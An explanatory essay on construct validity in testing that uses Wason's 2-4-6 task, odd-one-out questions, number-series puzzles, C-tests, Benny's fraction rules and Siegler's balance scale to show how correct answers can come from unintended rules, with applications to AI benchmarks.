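# When passing a test does not show the ability: construct validity of benchmarks that assume one intended rule

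## What a test score is taken to show

Construct validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support interpreting a test score as a measure of a construct, psychologists' term for something that nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety, reasoning or a grasp of fractions. The idea comes from mid-twentieth-century psychological testing, and researchers now apply it to benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks used to score and compare AI models.

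When a test has right and wrong answers, the designer of an item usually has a way of solving it in mind, the intended rule, and takes a right answer as a sign that the test-taker used it. That inference is often reasonable, but a different rule can produce the same answer, so a high score may come from something other than the ability the test is named for.

### Constructs and validity

In the early 1950s, a committee of the American Psychological Association tried to specify what test makers should investigate before publishing a test. This was easy for some tests. An employer can justify having applicants handle blocks if the scores predict something about the job, and a spelling test can sample the words that pupils ought to know. Neither approach works for a trait such as anxiety, because no single outcome counts as its true measure and no list of tasks covers it fully. *Construct Validity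 in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) developed the idea of construct validity for these cases. It defines a construct as an attribute that the investigator postulates and assumes to be reflected in test performance. People who have the attribute will, in a certain situation, act in a certain way with some probability.

Their imaginary example starts from a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety, but it might also measure academic ambition, since ambitious students would sweat at the news too. They then add that scores correlate with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness (0.45), the degree to which painful electric shocks disrupt a person's thinking (0.55) and an existing anxiety scale (0.68), but hardly at all with social class, career aims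 or values. The near-zero correlations matter as much as the high ones, because academic ambition should correlate with at least some of those three, so it now looks like a poor explanation of the scores.

Cronbach and Meehl held that a construct is "at best adopted, never demonstrated". They also insisted that an investigator validates an inference from a test score, not the test itself, so a test's scores can support some interpretations but not others.

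In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), the testing specialist Messick described two ways in which inferring a construct from a test score can go wrong. The first, construct underrepresentation, occurs when a test measures too little of the construct, as a driving test would if it took place entirely in an empty car park. The second, construct-irrelevant variance, occurs when scores vary with something besides the construct. This can make a test harder, as when heavy reading in a test of subject knowledge lowers the marks of poor readers. It can also make a test easier and scores too high, as when the format of a question contains a clue or some pupils already know the passage in a reading test. Messick acknowledged that people can disagree about what is irrelevant. Skill in communicating mathematical ideas may seem irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but it is part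 of the broader "mathematical power" described in the standards of the American council of mathematics teachers.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applies this to language models, AI systems that learn from large quantities of text. It treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand for a phenomenon. In GSM8K, a popular benchmark of school mathematics problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering grade-school word problems, and the metric checks only whether the final answer exactly matches the answer key. Any conclusion about reasoning therefore needs an argument connecting the phenomenon, task and metric, and construct validity depends on how good that argument is.

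### Performance and competence

Much of this rests on a distinction the linguist Chomsky drew in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965) between competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, and performance, the use of it. Recorded speech is full of false starts and changes of plan, so it never matches that knowledge exactly. Linguists, like children learning to talk, have to use performance to infer the system of rules that the speaker has mastered. Chomsky thought that asking speakers would not settle what the rules are, because most of them lie beyond speakers' awareness and speakers' reports about their own competence may be wrong.

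In testing generally, performance is what the test-taker does on the test, usually recorded as a score, and competence is the general ability that people take the score to reflect. A test-taker can score well without having the ability, or score poorly despite having it.

A test-taker can have an ability and fail to show it. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, gives the example of babies, who drop their favourite toys with no apparent worry about gravity. But when infants watch a puppet show, they stare longer at an unsupported object that floats than at one resting on a surface, as if the floating surprised them. They knew that unsupported objects fall but had poor control of their hands. Motor control is an auxiliary demand here, something the situation requires besides the construct. Removing such a demand does not always reveal a hidden ability.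 Chimpanzees may lack the vocal tract for English, so researchers raised a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky with sign language instead. He learned some words and short phrases but never learned the syntax.

The opposite error is to credit a test-taker with a competence it lacks, and a test built around one intended rule makes this error more likely. Humans and machines can perform alike for different underlying reasons, which Firestone calls the familiar form of the problem. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a framework for psychological research on language models, finds that work in the area often overlooks the distinction between similar performance and similar mechanisms. It cites failure patterns very unlike human ones as evidence that the first need not come from the second. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) describes models that did well on established reasoning benchmarks but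 then struggled with tasks in invented languages. Its preferred explanation is that at least some of the benchmarks lack construct validity.

### The 2-4-6 task

A small experiment shows that a right answer can fail to identify the rule behind it. In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) asked 29 psychology students, tested individually, to discover a simple rule. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order, but the students were told at the start only that it was simple and that 2, 4, 6 fitted it. They then wrote down more sets of three numbers, with a reason for each set, and after every set Wason told them whether it fitted. He asked them to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident.

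The starting triple suggests a much more specific rule than "rising numbers", such as even numbers rising by two. A student with that guess tries 8, 10, 12 and is told that it fits. The triple 20, 22, 24 also fits, as would every other triple that follows the guess, because even numbers rising by two are always rising numbers.

| Triple | Even numbers rising by two | Numbers adding up to twelve | Any rising numbers |
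|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 6 | fits | fits | fits |
| 8, 10, 12 | fits | does not fit | fits |
| 20, 22, 24 | fits | does not fit | fits |
| 6, 4, 2 | does not fit | fits | does not fit |
| 1, 17, 23 | does not fit | does not fit | fits |

Trying 8, 10, 12 rules out "numbers which add up to twelve", a rule that one student announced. It cannot separate "even numbers rising by two" from "any rising numbers", because both rules allow it. Trying 6, 4, 2 doesn't help either, since both rules exclude it. The triple 1, 17, 23 can separate them, because only the second rule allows it. An item is diagnostic for a pair of candidate rules if the two rules give different answers on it.

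Six of the 29 students announced the correct rule at their first attempt. Thirteen announced one wrong rule, nine announced two or more, and one never announced a rule. The most common first mistake was "increasing intervals of two". Students who began with a wrong rule had tried an average of 3.68 triples before announcing it, compared with 8.0 for the six who were right first time. Wason also calculated the ratio of triples that conflicted with a student's stated reasons to triples that agreed with them. It averaged 1.79 among the six successful students and 0.24 among the 22 who started with a wrong rule, 15 of whom had tried no conflicting triples. One 19-year-old student, who gave up after 45 minutes, tried 1, 3, 5, then 16, 18, 20, then 99, 101, 103, and concluded that the rule was adding two, since the numbers "can hardly have any other connection".

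The experiment's design partly explains these results. Wason chose a rule wider than the ones that 2, 4, 6 brings to mind, so that examples drawn from a student's own guess would almost never refute it. If his rule had been narrower than the guess (for example, even numbers rising by two and all below 20), testing examples that fit the guess would have exposed the mistake as soon as a student tried 20, 22, 24. He also acknowledged that number-series puzzles, which assume one correct continuation, might have led students to expect that only one rule could fit. Ten of the 13 students who made a single wrong announcement found the right rule at their next one, once they knew they had been wrong. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about human reasoning than its fame might suggest, but this does not affect the logic of the table.

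An examiner is in much the same position as those students. The examiner guesses that the test-taker is using the intended rule and chooses items to check that guess. If another rule gives the same answers to every item, a perfect score doesn't show which of the two rules the test-taker used.

### Which rivals a pass rules out

The point has a simple formal statement. Treat a rule as anything that assigns an answer to every possible item, and write r(x) for the answer that rule r gives to item x. A test consists of items x₁, …, xₙ with correct answers a₁, …, aₙ. Someone who follows a rule without slips and gets full marks must be following a member of the set

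S = { r : r(xᵢ) = aᵢ for every i from 1 to n }.

The set S contains the intended rule and every rival rule that gives the same answers on the test's n items, however differently those rivals behave elsewhere. Another item shrinks S only if some rule still in the set gets that item wrong, so a thousand items of one kind can rule out no more rivals than ten. A pass therefore supports the intended rule only against rivals that would have answered at least one item wrong.

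Real test-takers make careless errors and few tests demand full marks, so the practical version has to deal in probabilities. Let I be the hypothesis that the test-taker uses the intended rule, and R the hypothesis that they use one particular rival. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, has this odds form:

P(I | pass) / P(R | pass) = [ P(I) / P(R) ] × [ P(pass | I) / P(pass | R) ]

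Here P(pass | I) means the probability of a pass if I is true. The odds before the test, P(I) / P(R), come from what the examiner already knew. The test contributes only the ratio P(pass | I) / P(pass | R).

To see how much that ratio can vary, suppose the examiner starts out thinking I and R equally likely, and that someone using the intended rule would pass nine times in ten. Suppose the test also has enough diagnostic items that someone using the rival would pass only one time in twenty. The ratio is 0.90 / 0.05 = 18. After a pass, the odds are 18 to 1 in favour of the intended rule, or a probability of about 95 per cent if I and R are the only possibilities.

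Suppose only the items change, so that they seldom separate the two rules and someone using the rival would pass three times in four. The ratio is then 0.90 / 0.75 = 1.2, the odds after a pass are 6 to 5, and the probability rises from 50 per cent to only about 55. The test-taker may have done equally well in both cases. The probabilities differ only because someone using the rival rule would pass at a different rate, and that rate can't be read from an answer sheet.

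The examiner's conclusion also depends on the starting odds. If an examiner initially thought the rival rule three times as likely as the intended one, a pass on a test with the diagnostic items would bring the odds to 6 to 1 in favour of the intended rule. Without those items, a pass would still leave the odds at 5 to 2 in favour of the rival.

The calculation covers only rivals that somebody has thought of, so odds of 18 to 1 against one rival do not protect against another that nobody considered. Cronbach and Meehl partly addressed this by arguing that successful predictions about very different kinds of behaviour make an equally effective alternative unlikely, and carry more weight than successes with very similar behaviours.

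### Unintended rules, shortcuts and memorised answers

Complaints that someone "got the right answer the wrong way" often treat different problems as one, though they need different checks. For example, a test might ask pupils whether each of the numbers 9, 36, 40, 52, 63 and 71 is divisible by three. The designer expects them to divide and look for a remainder.

One pupil adds up the digits of each number and checks whether the total is divisible by three. This is an unintended rule, a method that differs from the designer's but gives the right answer on the items given. Because it is correct for every whole number, no further item of this kind could reveal it. A tester would have to look at the pupil's working, or ask. Messick thought that directly studying the processes behind answers was possibly the most illuminating evidence. The simplest method he mentions is having people think aloud,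 though Chomsky's warning about self-reports applies here too. People disagree about whether this pupil has the ability the designer meant to test.

Another pupil says yes to any number ending in 3, 6 or 9, and also scores six out of six. The rule gives the wrong answer for 12, which is divisible by three, and for 13, which is not. It is a shortcut, an unintended rule that works on the test but fails on other cases where a pupil with the ability would succeed.

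A third pupil has seen the answer sheet and remembers yes, yes, no, no, yes, no. This pupil has no method for new numbers and has to guess on fresh items of the same sort, such as 66 and 50, while the pupil who looks at last digits gets both right. The tester needs an item like 12 or 13 to expose the shortcut. A tester who only swaps in new numbers has therefore checked for memorised answers but may not have checked for shortcuts.

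With language models, the line between memorising answers and having the ability is harder to draw. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell lists data contamination, where a benchmark's questions appear in the model's training text, as one reason why scores can overstate ability. She separately lists approximate retrieval, Subbarao Kambhampati's term for cases in which a model has never seen the exact question but can interpolate an answer from similar material. Such a model would get some new questions right without having memorised the answers, but it may still have no rule that works far from its training text. Bean and colleagues suggest that designers who cannot agree on what a construct is should at least state what it excludes, for example that "repeating memorised answers is not reasoning". An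 exclusion like that is harder to write for shortcuts, because the designer has to think of the shortcut first.

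## Odd-one-out, sorting and number-series questions

Many test questions ask which item is the odd one out, which things belong together or which number comes next. Their marking schemes usually accept only one answer. That answer may seem obvious to the question's writer, but someone who answers differently can have just as good a reason.

### Cricket, football, billiards and hockey

In March 1959 The Times of London printed a letter from T. C. Batty, whose son had sat a school entrance examination that asked which of cricket, football, billiards and hockey was the odd one out. In *Billiards, Bubbles, And Better Tests*, Bracey (1992) thought that perhaps nobody had shown the weaknesses of multiple-choice testing with more humour than Batty. The mathematician Banesh Hoffmann opened his book against such tests, *The Tyranny of Testing* (1962), with the same letter.

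Batty chose billiards because it is the only one of the four that people play indoors. A colleague chose football because players of the other three games hit the ball with an implement. A neighbour chose cricket because the other games all involve putting the ball into a net of some kind (a billiard table has pockets). Batty's nine-year-old son chose hockey, which he considered a girls' game. Billiards is also the only one without teams, and football is the only one with an inflated ball. Hoffmann at first thought hockey had by far the weakest case. He then noticed that being the only game without a good case made hockey stand out, and so perhaps made it the best answer.

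A child who answers by underlining one word doesn't show the examiner why they chose it. Suppose the examiners wanted billiards because it is played indoors. A child who picked billiards as the only game without teams would get the mark by using an unintended rule. A child who picked football because it is played without a bat, stick or cue would be marked wrong, even though the question was presumably meant to test whether children notice such differences.

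Test publishers can reasonably reply that nobody judges a child on one question. They try questions out in advance and keep the ones on which pupils who choose the official answer also do well on the rest of the test. This helps to justify using total scores to compare large groups, but it does little for a child who had a good reason for choosing football. The check also can't show what a question measures, because if successful pupils have mostly learned what kind of answer examiners like, a question that tests this knowledge will pass too.

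### Sorting by use and by category

The examiners and Batty's son at least knew the same games. In the 1960s, a team of American psychologists that included Michael Cole and Joseph Glick took sorting tasks to the Kpelle, a people in Liberia who mostly farmed rice. *You Can't Take It With You* (Greenfield, 1997) describes one task with 20 objects that divided evenly into foods, implements, food containers and clothing. The researchers expected four groups of five. The participants kept pairing things that people use together, such as a potato and a knife, because "you take the knife and cut the potato". They often added that a wise man could only do it that way. When the exasperated researchers finally asked, "How would a fool do it?", the participants sorted the objects into the four expected categories.

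The story is better sourced than many famous anecdotes because Glick, who belonged to the team, told it himself in a conference paper in Chicago in February 1968. It is still an anecdote, because the passages that Greenfield quotes contain no figures for how many people heard the question or how many then sorted by category. Retelling has also changed it. Shields (2008), in *How Would a Fool Do It?*, quotes a New Yorker article in which Malcolm Gladwell described the task as a version of the similarities test from the WISC, a standard intelligence test for children. In that test, children say how two things are alike and do no sorting.

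There are 488,864,376 ways to divide 20 objects into four groups of five, so luck is not a plausible explanation of the category sort. Anyone who produced it must have been able to group the objects by category, since the word "fool" could hardly have taught them how. Even a single case would therefore show that a "wrong" answer can hide the ability. Without the missing figures, though, the anecdote can't show how common this was among the Kpelle.

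The participants did not share the researchers' idea of a clever answer. Greenfield's reading is that they thought the answers the researchers considered intelligent were foolish. In Firestone's terms, knowing which grouping the tester preferred was an auxiliary demand, and the researchers mistook a failure to meet it for a failure to categorise.

More systematic studies only partly support this. *Culture and Thought* (Cole and Scribner, 1974) reports a study in which Scribner gave Kpelle adults and children 25 familiar objects from five categories, including hunting implements, clothes and sewing things. She chose objects that people could group just as easily by use, such as a needle, scissors and a shirt. Each group had to contain at least three objects, and each person kept sorting until they made the same groups twice in a row. High-school students almost always sorted by category. Adults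 who worked for cash or lived in a village on a road mostly did so too, though none of them had been to school or could read. Category sorting was much less common among farmers in a village five hours' walk from the nearest road, but it still occurred, so it is too simple to say that the Kpelle sort by use.

Scribner also asked people to explain their groups. Seventy per cent of the remote villagers gave reasons unconnected with the objects, such as "my sense told me to do it this way". The unschooled adults sorted by category at least as much as schoolchildren aged 10 to 14, but the schoolchildren were much more likely to name the category or a shared property. A tester who marked the explanations would have missed an ability that the sorting showed. So asking for reasons, which seems the obvious fix for the question about the four games, can add a new auxiliary demand.

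Memory experiments by the same team also showed that people can have categories without using them unprompted. In *The Cultural Context of Learning and Thinking*, Cole, Gay and colleagues (1971) describe reading lists of 20 common objects to Kpelle participants, who then recalled as many as they could in any order. When the lists mixed the categories, participants recalled foods with foods or clothes with clothes no more often than chance. When the experimenters read out each category as a block, recall by category started well above chance. The order in which participants recalled the objects was almost unrelated to the order in which they heard them, so they were not simply repeating the list. A researcher who used only the mixed lists might have concluded that the Kpelle did not organise these objects by category at all.

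A more polite version of Glick's question is to ask for another way of sorting. Cole and Scribner describe a study in Nigeria by Price-Williams, who gave Tiv children familiar plants and model animals and kept asking for new groupings until they had no more. The youngest, aged six, found three or four, and 11-year-olds found about six. He found no consistent difference between children who went to school and those who didn't. A person's first grouping shows which one they prefer or think the tester wants, so the tester has to ask at least once more to find out which others they can produce.

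### Two rules for one series

Number series look safer, because arithmetic seems to leave less room for custom. Take 1, 2, 4, 8, 16. Most people see doubling and continue with 32. But suppose someone marks points on a circle, joins every pair with a straight line and counts the pieces into which the lines cut the disc. One point gives 1 piece, and two, three, four and five points give 2, 4, 8 and 16. Six points give at most 31. The nth term under each rule is:

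doubling: 2ⁿ⁻¹

pieces of the disc: (n⁴ − 6n³ + 23n² − 18n + 24) / 24

Nor does the choice stop at two. For any number c, the formula

2ⁿ⁻¹ + (c − 32)(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5) / 120

gives 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and then c. The added part is zero for the first five terms, because one of its brackets is always zero, and it equals c − 32 at the sixth. If the examiner prints 32 as well, the disc rule drops out, but a formula with one more bracket can still produce any seventh term.

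The philosopher Nelson Goodman found the same difficulty in reasoning from evidence generally, and illustrated it in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) with an invented word, "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a certain time t, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined before t is both green and grue. The observations therefore fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two statements imply different colours for every emerald not examined before t.

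Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) applies the problem to the person following the rule. It draws on Wittgenstein's remark that any course of action can be made out to accord with a rule. Kripke imagines someone who has never added numbers as large as 57 and now works out 68 + 57. The answer should be 125. But perhaps by "plus" this person always meant "quus", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. All the person's past answers fit both rules. Someone marking an addition test with no number above 56 likewise cannot tell whether the test-taker means plus or quus, because the test contains no diagnostic item for the two rules.

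Kripke's sceptic goes further and says that no fact about the person, even a mental one, makes it true that they meant plus. One objection is that they would have said 125 if asked. Kripke replied that people are also disposed to make mistakes, and that nobody has any disposition to add numbers too long to take in during a lifetime. Philosophers still disagree about whether this reply works. Testers don't have to settle the dispute, because the problem with tests depends only on the weaker point that a finite set of answers always fits more than one rule.

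### The simplest rule

Nobody expects a child to continue the series with 31, or to suspect a classmate of quadding instead of adding. The usual reply to all these examples is that a series question comes with an unspoken instruction to find the simplest rule that fits, and that this rule is the intended one. Designers of grid puzzles for AI models rely on the same assumption. The reply is incomplete, but it does rule out the formula with c in it and explain why so many people agree on 32.

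It needs some way of measuring simplicity, but Goodman had already seen why this is hard. "Grue" looks more complicated than "green" because its definition mentions a time, but that depends on which words a speaker starts with. Goodman's word "bleen" applies to blue things examined before t and to green things not examined before t. A speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to mention a time to define "green", as grue if examined before t and bleen otherwise. Goodman's own solution was to prefer words that people have used in many past predictions, which he called entrenched. That relies on a community's habits rather than on simplicity, so it would favour the examiner's answer only among people who share the examiner's habits.

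### C-tests

The C-test, which José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado introduced in 1998, makes the appeal to simplicity exact. A program in a very small computer language generates each series of letters. An easy item is a, d, g, j, which continues with m. A harder one is a, a, z, c, y, e, x, where one series runs backwards from a through z, y and x while the other takes every second letter, so that g comes next. The difficulty of a series x is its Levin complexity, after the computer scientist Leonid Levin:

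Kt(x) = the minimum, over all programs p that produce x, of [ length of p in bits + log₂(number of steps p takes) ]

A series is therefore simple if some short program produces it reasonably quickly.

The designers also wanted items without rival answers. Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, explains their requirement of "unquestionability", which means that no program of similar length may fit the letters shown and continue them differently. The series a, b, b, c, c fails this requirement because two programs of about equal length fit it. "Write the nth letter n times" gives c next, while "write a once and every other letter twice" gives d. Showing one more letter would rule out one of them. The requirement improves on the question about the four games because the designer has to look for rival answers before using an item.

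The length of a program still depends on the language it is in. If a language has a ready-made instruction for writing things twice, d becomes the simpler continuation of a, b, b, c, c. An instruction for repeating the nth letter n times would favour c. A theorem limits the damage. For any two general-purpose languages U and V, the lengths K of the shortest programs for the same series x satisfy

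| K_U(x) − K_V(x) | ≤ C

where C is the same for every x. The constant is roughly the length of a program that translates one language into the other, as Hernández-Orallo notes. For a series of a million letters it hardly matters. For five letters it can be far larger than the difference between the rival rules, and test questions are short.

In Hernández-Orallo's new version, C-test ONE, the rules are English phrases, which are closer to people's own descriptions than the minimal computer language of the original test. A phrase's length in bits depends on the probability a language model assigns to its words, so more surprising phrases count as longer. One series runs Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro, and its rule is "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy". That rule would need an impractically long program in the original language, because the program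 would have to contain the list of countries. A rival rule also has to differ by more than an added exception. "Clockwise from Italy, except Croatia" doesn't count, and nor would quus, provided that the language has no short word for it.

The results allow a partial check on the simplicity reply. In practice, a series counted as unquestionable if a search, in which a separate language model proposed rival rules, found no simple rival. Of 107 series that ran reliably, 71 counted as unquestionable when the language model Qwen3-14B measured the simplicity of the rules, 76 with the smaller Qwen3-8B, and 80 with Phi-4-reasoning, a model from another company. Whether a series had only one acceptable answer thus depended on which model measured simplicity. Some of that variation may come from the search, since nobody can list every rival rule.

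Among test-takers who share a language of description, simplicity does predict rather well how often they find the intended answer. For 51 of the series, Hernández-Orallo calculated difficulty from the smallest hint that got Qwen3-14B to the right continuation, plus a term for how long the model then took to work it out. When he gave the series to 12 other language models, their success fell as difficulty rose, with a rank correlation of −0.79. But all 12 had learned from large amounts of human writing, much as Qwen3-14B had, so the reply should work best for them. The result is weak evidence about someone who never learned the order of the countries around the Mediterranean. Hernández-Orallo acknowledges that the items are in English and dominated by Western culture, and suggests making versions for other languages and cultures.

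Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues (2026), in *SuperARC*, aim instead for a measure that does not depend on human culture. Hernández-Orallo objects that their series, which are mostly binary, are not checked for rival continuations. Binary code is also still a language of description, and few people think in it. Designers of tests for humans have long had the same aim, but *The Illusion of Culture-free Intelligence Testing* calls culture-free intelligence a contradiction in terms.

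Even if everyone agreed on the right answer, a correct answer would not show how the test-taker found it. *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (2015) considers a program that can continue only arithmetic and geometric series. It would solve a, a, a, a, a, a, a but not a, a, c, a, e, a, g, and it would score well on any test with enough arithmetic or geometric series. An actual program passed IQ tests in much this way, using ready-made rules for common sequences. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo explain in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* (2012) that its design exploited the few formats that most IQ questions use, such as filling in a missing letter or number. It produced the answers the examiners intended by relying on a list of question types that its programmers had drawn up in advance.

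## School arithmetic and the balance scale: finding the rule a child uses

The program that passed IQ tests had a ready-made rule for each familiar kind of question. Some children get through school arithmetic in a similar way. *Benny's Conception of Rules and Answers in IPI Mathematics* (Erlwanger, 1973) describes a twelve-year-old American boy who believed that fractions alone had "100 different kinds of rules".

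### Benny

Benny's class used Individually Prescribed Instruction (IPI). Pupils worked alone through a fixed sequence of exercises and tests, and needed about 80 per cent on a test to move on. Benny had used IPI since second grade and was in the small group that had passed the most units in the class. His teacher considered him one of her best mathematics pupils. Erlwanger was there to help struggling children, and started talking to Benny because the boy was willing.

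When Erlwanger asked Benny to write 2/10 as a decimal, Benny wrote 1.2. He had added the top and bottom numbers to get 12 and then put in a decimal point. By the same method 5/10, 4/11 and 11/4 all became 1.5, which didn't bother him. To add .3 and .4, he added 3 and 4, counted one decimal place in each number, and gave his answer two places, which made it .07. He multiplied in the same way and correctly got .024 for .2 × .3 × .4 and 3.2 for 8 × .4.

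Counting up the decimal places is the standard way to place the point in a product and always works, but it gives the wrong answer for a sum of two positive numbers if either has a decimal place. A test of decimal multiplication, however long, might therefore not have revealed that Benny did not know what the point was for, whereas one addition problem would have. His method for adding fractions also worked only on some problems. When the denominators were equal, he correctly added just the numerators, but for 6/10 + 20/100 he added both the numerators and the denominators and got 26/110.

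An aide marked Benny's tests against a key that had one answer for each problem. Benny knew that 2/4 and 1/2 were the same number, and that the aide would mark 2/4 wrong if the key had 1/2, but he wrongly concluded that his other rejected answers were also correct ones in the wrong form. He worked out 2 + .8 as 1.0 and 2 + 8/10 as 2 8/10, and told Erlwanger that these were really the same. So when he scored below 80 per cent, he passed by looking for a pattern in the correct answers and changing his own to fit, which he called "a wild goose chase". The aide returned his work directly to him, and his teacher never had a reason to ask how he had done it.

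Erlwanger asked Benny about his answers, and at first gave no hint of which were correct. He also tried Benny's methods on new numbers, which is how 4/11 and 11/4 came up. He visited twice a week for eight weeks and gave Benny remedial lessons. Five weeks later Benny correctly turned 29/10 into 2.9 and 8/100 into .08, but he still gave .07 for .3 + .4. He gave .7 for 3/10 + 4/10 and saw no conflict, because the second sum had no decimals. Adding heights troubled him more. He was 157.5 cm tall and his friend was 145.5 cm, and he knew the total was 303.0 cm, but his rule gave 30.30.

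Erlwanger published interviews but no marked tests, so it is hard to tell how much of Benny's progress came from rules that happened to work and how much from trying to match the answer key. One boy also cannot show how common the problem is. Leatham and Winiecke (2014), in *The case of the Case of Benny*, counted 311 citations of the study in 253 publications, and in 79 of them the point was that correct answers do not imply understanding. A single case can support that point, but it is weaker evidence about most pupils with high marks, or even most pupils in IPI.

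### Subtraction bugs

Benny's mistakes were regular enough to predict. Brown, Burton and VanLehn found the same regularity on a much larger scale when they used two computer programs, BUGGY and DEBUGGY, to look for systematic mistakes in thousands of pupils' subtraction tests. *Repair Theory* (Brown and VanLehn, 1980) defines a bug as a precise faulty version of the correct procedure. Anyone who knows a pupil's bug can predict which problems the pupil will get wrong and the digits of the wrong answers. Brown and VanLehn accepted that a bug existed only if it could generate the answers to an entire test, which helps to separate bugs from careless slips.

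One bug in their catalogue is to take the smaller digit from the larger in every column, so that 81 − 38 comes to 57. Another is to change a zero to a nine when borrowing from it without then borrowing from the next column, so that 306 − 187 comes to 219. A pupil with the first bug correctly answers every problem that needs no borrowing, so on a ten-question test with two borrowing problems that pupil would score 80 per cent, Benny's pass mark. A teacher would learn more from the two wrong answers than from the eight right ones, because many bugs produce the same right answers but tend to produce different wrong ones.

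Teaching examples, like test items, can fail to separate a wrong rule from the right one. Some pupils borrow in every column, even when they don't need to. Brown and VanLehn quote a suggestion that these pupils may have seen a run of examples in which borrowing was always necessary. They could not have learned from those examples that their rule was too broad, just as the students in Wason's experiment who tried only even numbers rising by two got no correction. Tatsuoka, Birenbaum and colleagues, in *Psychometric Approach to Error Analysis on Response Patterns of Achievement Tests*, studied faulty rules for arithmetic with negative numbers, and expected the scoring of such tests to be much more valid if it took account of pupils' misconceptions.

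### Siegler's balance scale

The subtraction researchers mostly collected mistakes first and then looked for the procedures behind them. The psychologist Robert Siegler instead began with a few rules that children might use and chose problems on which those rules would give different answers.

Siegler adapted his task from earlier work by Inhelder and Piaget. A child sees a balance scale with pegs at equal distances along each arm and some number of identical weights on each side. A pin holds the scale still, and the child predicts which side will go down, or whether the scale will balance, when someone removes the pin. Jansen, Raijmakers and Visser (2007), in *Rule transition on the balance scale task*, explain that Siegler first interviewed children about their methods and then designed a test that did not depend on what they said. Asking test-takers for their rule, as Erlwanger did and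 as researchers now do with AI models, adds an auxiliary demand, since young children may misunderstand the adult or lack the words to explain their rule.

Siegler proposed four rules. Children using Rule I compare the number of weights on each side and ignore distance. Those using Rule II also look at distance, but only when the weights are equal. Those using Rule III always consider both, but guess when one side has more weight and the other has its weights further out. Those using Rule IV, the correct rule, multiply weight by distance on each side and predict that the side with the larger product (the torque) will go down.

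| Problem type | What the scale does | Rule I | Rule II | Rule III | Rule IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance: same weight, same distance | balances | right | right | right | right |
| Weight: only the weights differ | side with more weight goes down | right | right | right | right |
| Distance: only the distances differ | side with greater distance goes down | wrong: "balance" | right | right | right |
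| Conflict-weight | side with more weight goes down | right | right | guess | right |
| Conflict-distance | side with greater distance goes down | wrong: more weight | wrong: more weight | guess | right |
| Conflict-balance | balances | wrong: more weight | wrong: more weight | guess | right |

Each child answered 24 problems, four of each type, without seeing what the scale would do. Siegler counted a child as using a rule if at least 21 of the 24 answers matched the rule's predictions (McClelland and Jenkins, 1991, in *Nature, Nurture, and Connections*). About 90 per cent of the children fitted one of the four rules. Children up to about seven typically used Rule I, while college students used Rule III or IV. Luck can't explain the fit, because someone choosing at random among the three answers would come that close to Rule I about once in 16 million tests.

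A total score would have hidden much of what Siegler found. A child using Rule II gets 16 of the 24 problems right. A child using Rule III also gets 16 on average, from all 12 simple problems and a third of the 12 conflict problems. When children progress from Rule II to Rule III, their score on the four conflict-weight problems falls from all correct to about a third correct. They have started to use more of the relevant information, but a teacher who looked only at those four problems would think they were getting worse.

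### All 625 arrangements

A small balance scale has few enough problems to check them all. In the version Schmidt and Ling describe, each side has five pegs and holds one to five weights, all on the same peg. There are 5 × 5 = 25 ways to set up each side, so there are 25 × 25 = 625 problems in all.

Of the 625 problems, 25 have identical sides, 100 differ only in weight, and 100 differ only in distance. In the remaining 400, both differ. Half of these have more weight and greater distance on the same side. This type is not among Siegler's six, and all his rules get it right. The other 200 are conflict problems. Weight times distance is the same on both sides in 24 of them. The other 176 are split equally between conflict-weight and conflict-distance problems, 88 of each, because swapping the weights with the distances turns one kind into the other.

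The count also needs a rule that Siegler left off his list, which is to add weight and distance on each side and compare the sums. These are the numbers of arrangements that each rule gets right:

| Problem type | Arrangements | Weight alone (Rule I) | Distance as tie-breaker (Rule II) | Adding | Multiplying (Rule IV) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical sides | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Only weight differs | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
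| Only distance differs | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| More weight and distance on one side | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Conflict-weight | 88 | 88 | 88 | 64 | 88 |
| Conflict-distance | 88 | 0 | 0 | 64 | 88 |
| Conflict-balance | 24 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 24 |
| Total | 625 | 413 (66%) | 513 (82%) | 573 (92%) | 625 (100%) |

With an 80 per cent pass mark, a child who adds weight and distance would pass a test made up of all 625 arrangements. So would a child who considers distance only when the weights are equal, though neither child understands how the scale works.

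Adding gives the wrong answer on only 52 of the 625 arrangements. If an examiner picked ten arrangements at random, a child who adds would have about a 42 per cent chance of getting full marks. Even with 24 random problems, the chance would be about 12 per cent. Deliberately choosing problems that distinguish the rules is much more efficient. Suppose there are four weights on the first peg on the left and two weights on the third peg on the right. A child who goes by weight says the left side will go down. A child who adds gets five on each side and says the scale will balance. A child who multiplies compares four with six and correctly says the right side will go down. Only 22 of the arrangements produce three different answers like this. A single answer could still be a slip, so an examiner needs to use several of these problems.

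### Rules that were not on the list

A child who adds weight and distance would have been hard to spot in Siegler's scheme, because such a child gets the simple problems right and an uneven selection of the conflict problems, much like a child who guesses under Rule III. *The Balance-Scale Dilemma* reports a study of high-school students in which those whom Siegler's scoring put under Rule III were not all doing the same thing. Some were using rules that nobody had identified. The test became more informative when the researchers included two more rules, one of which was the addition rule.

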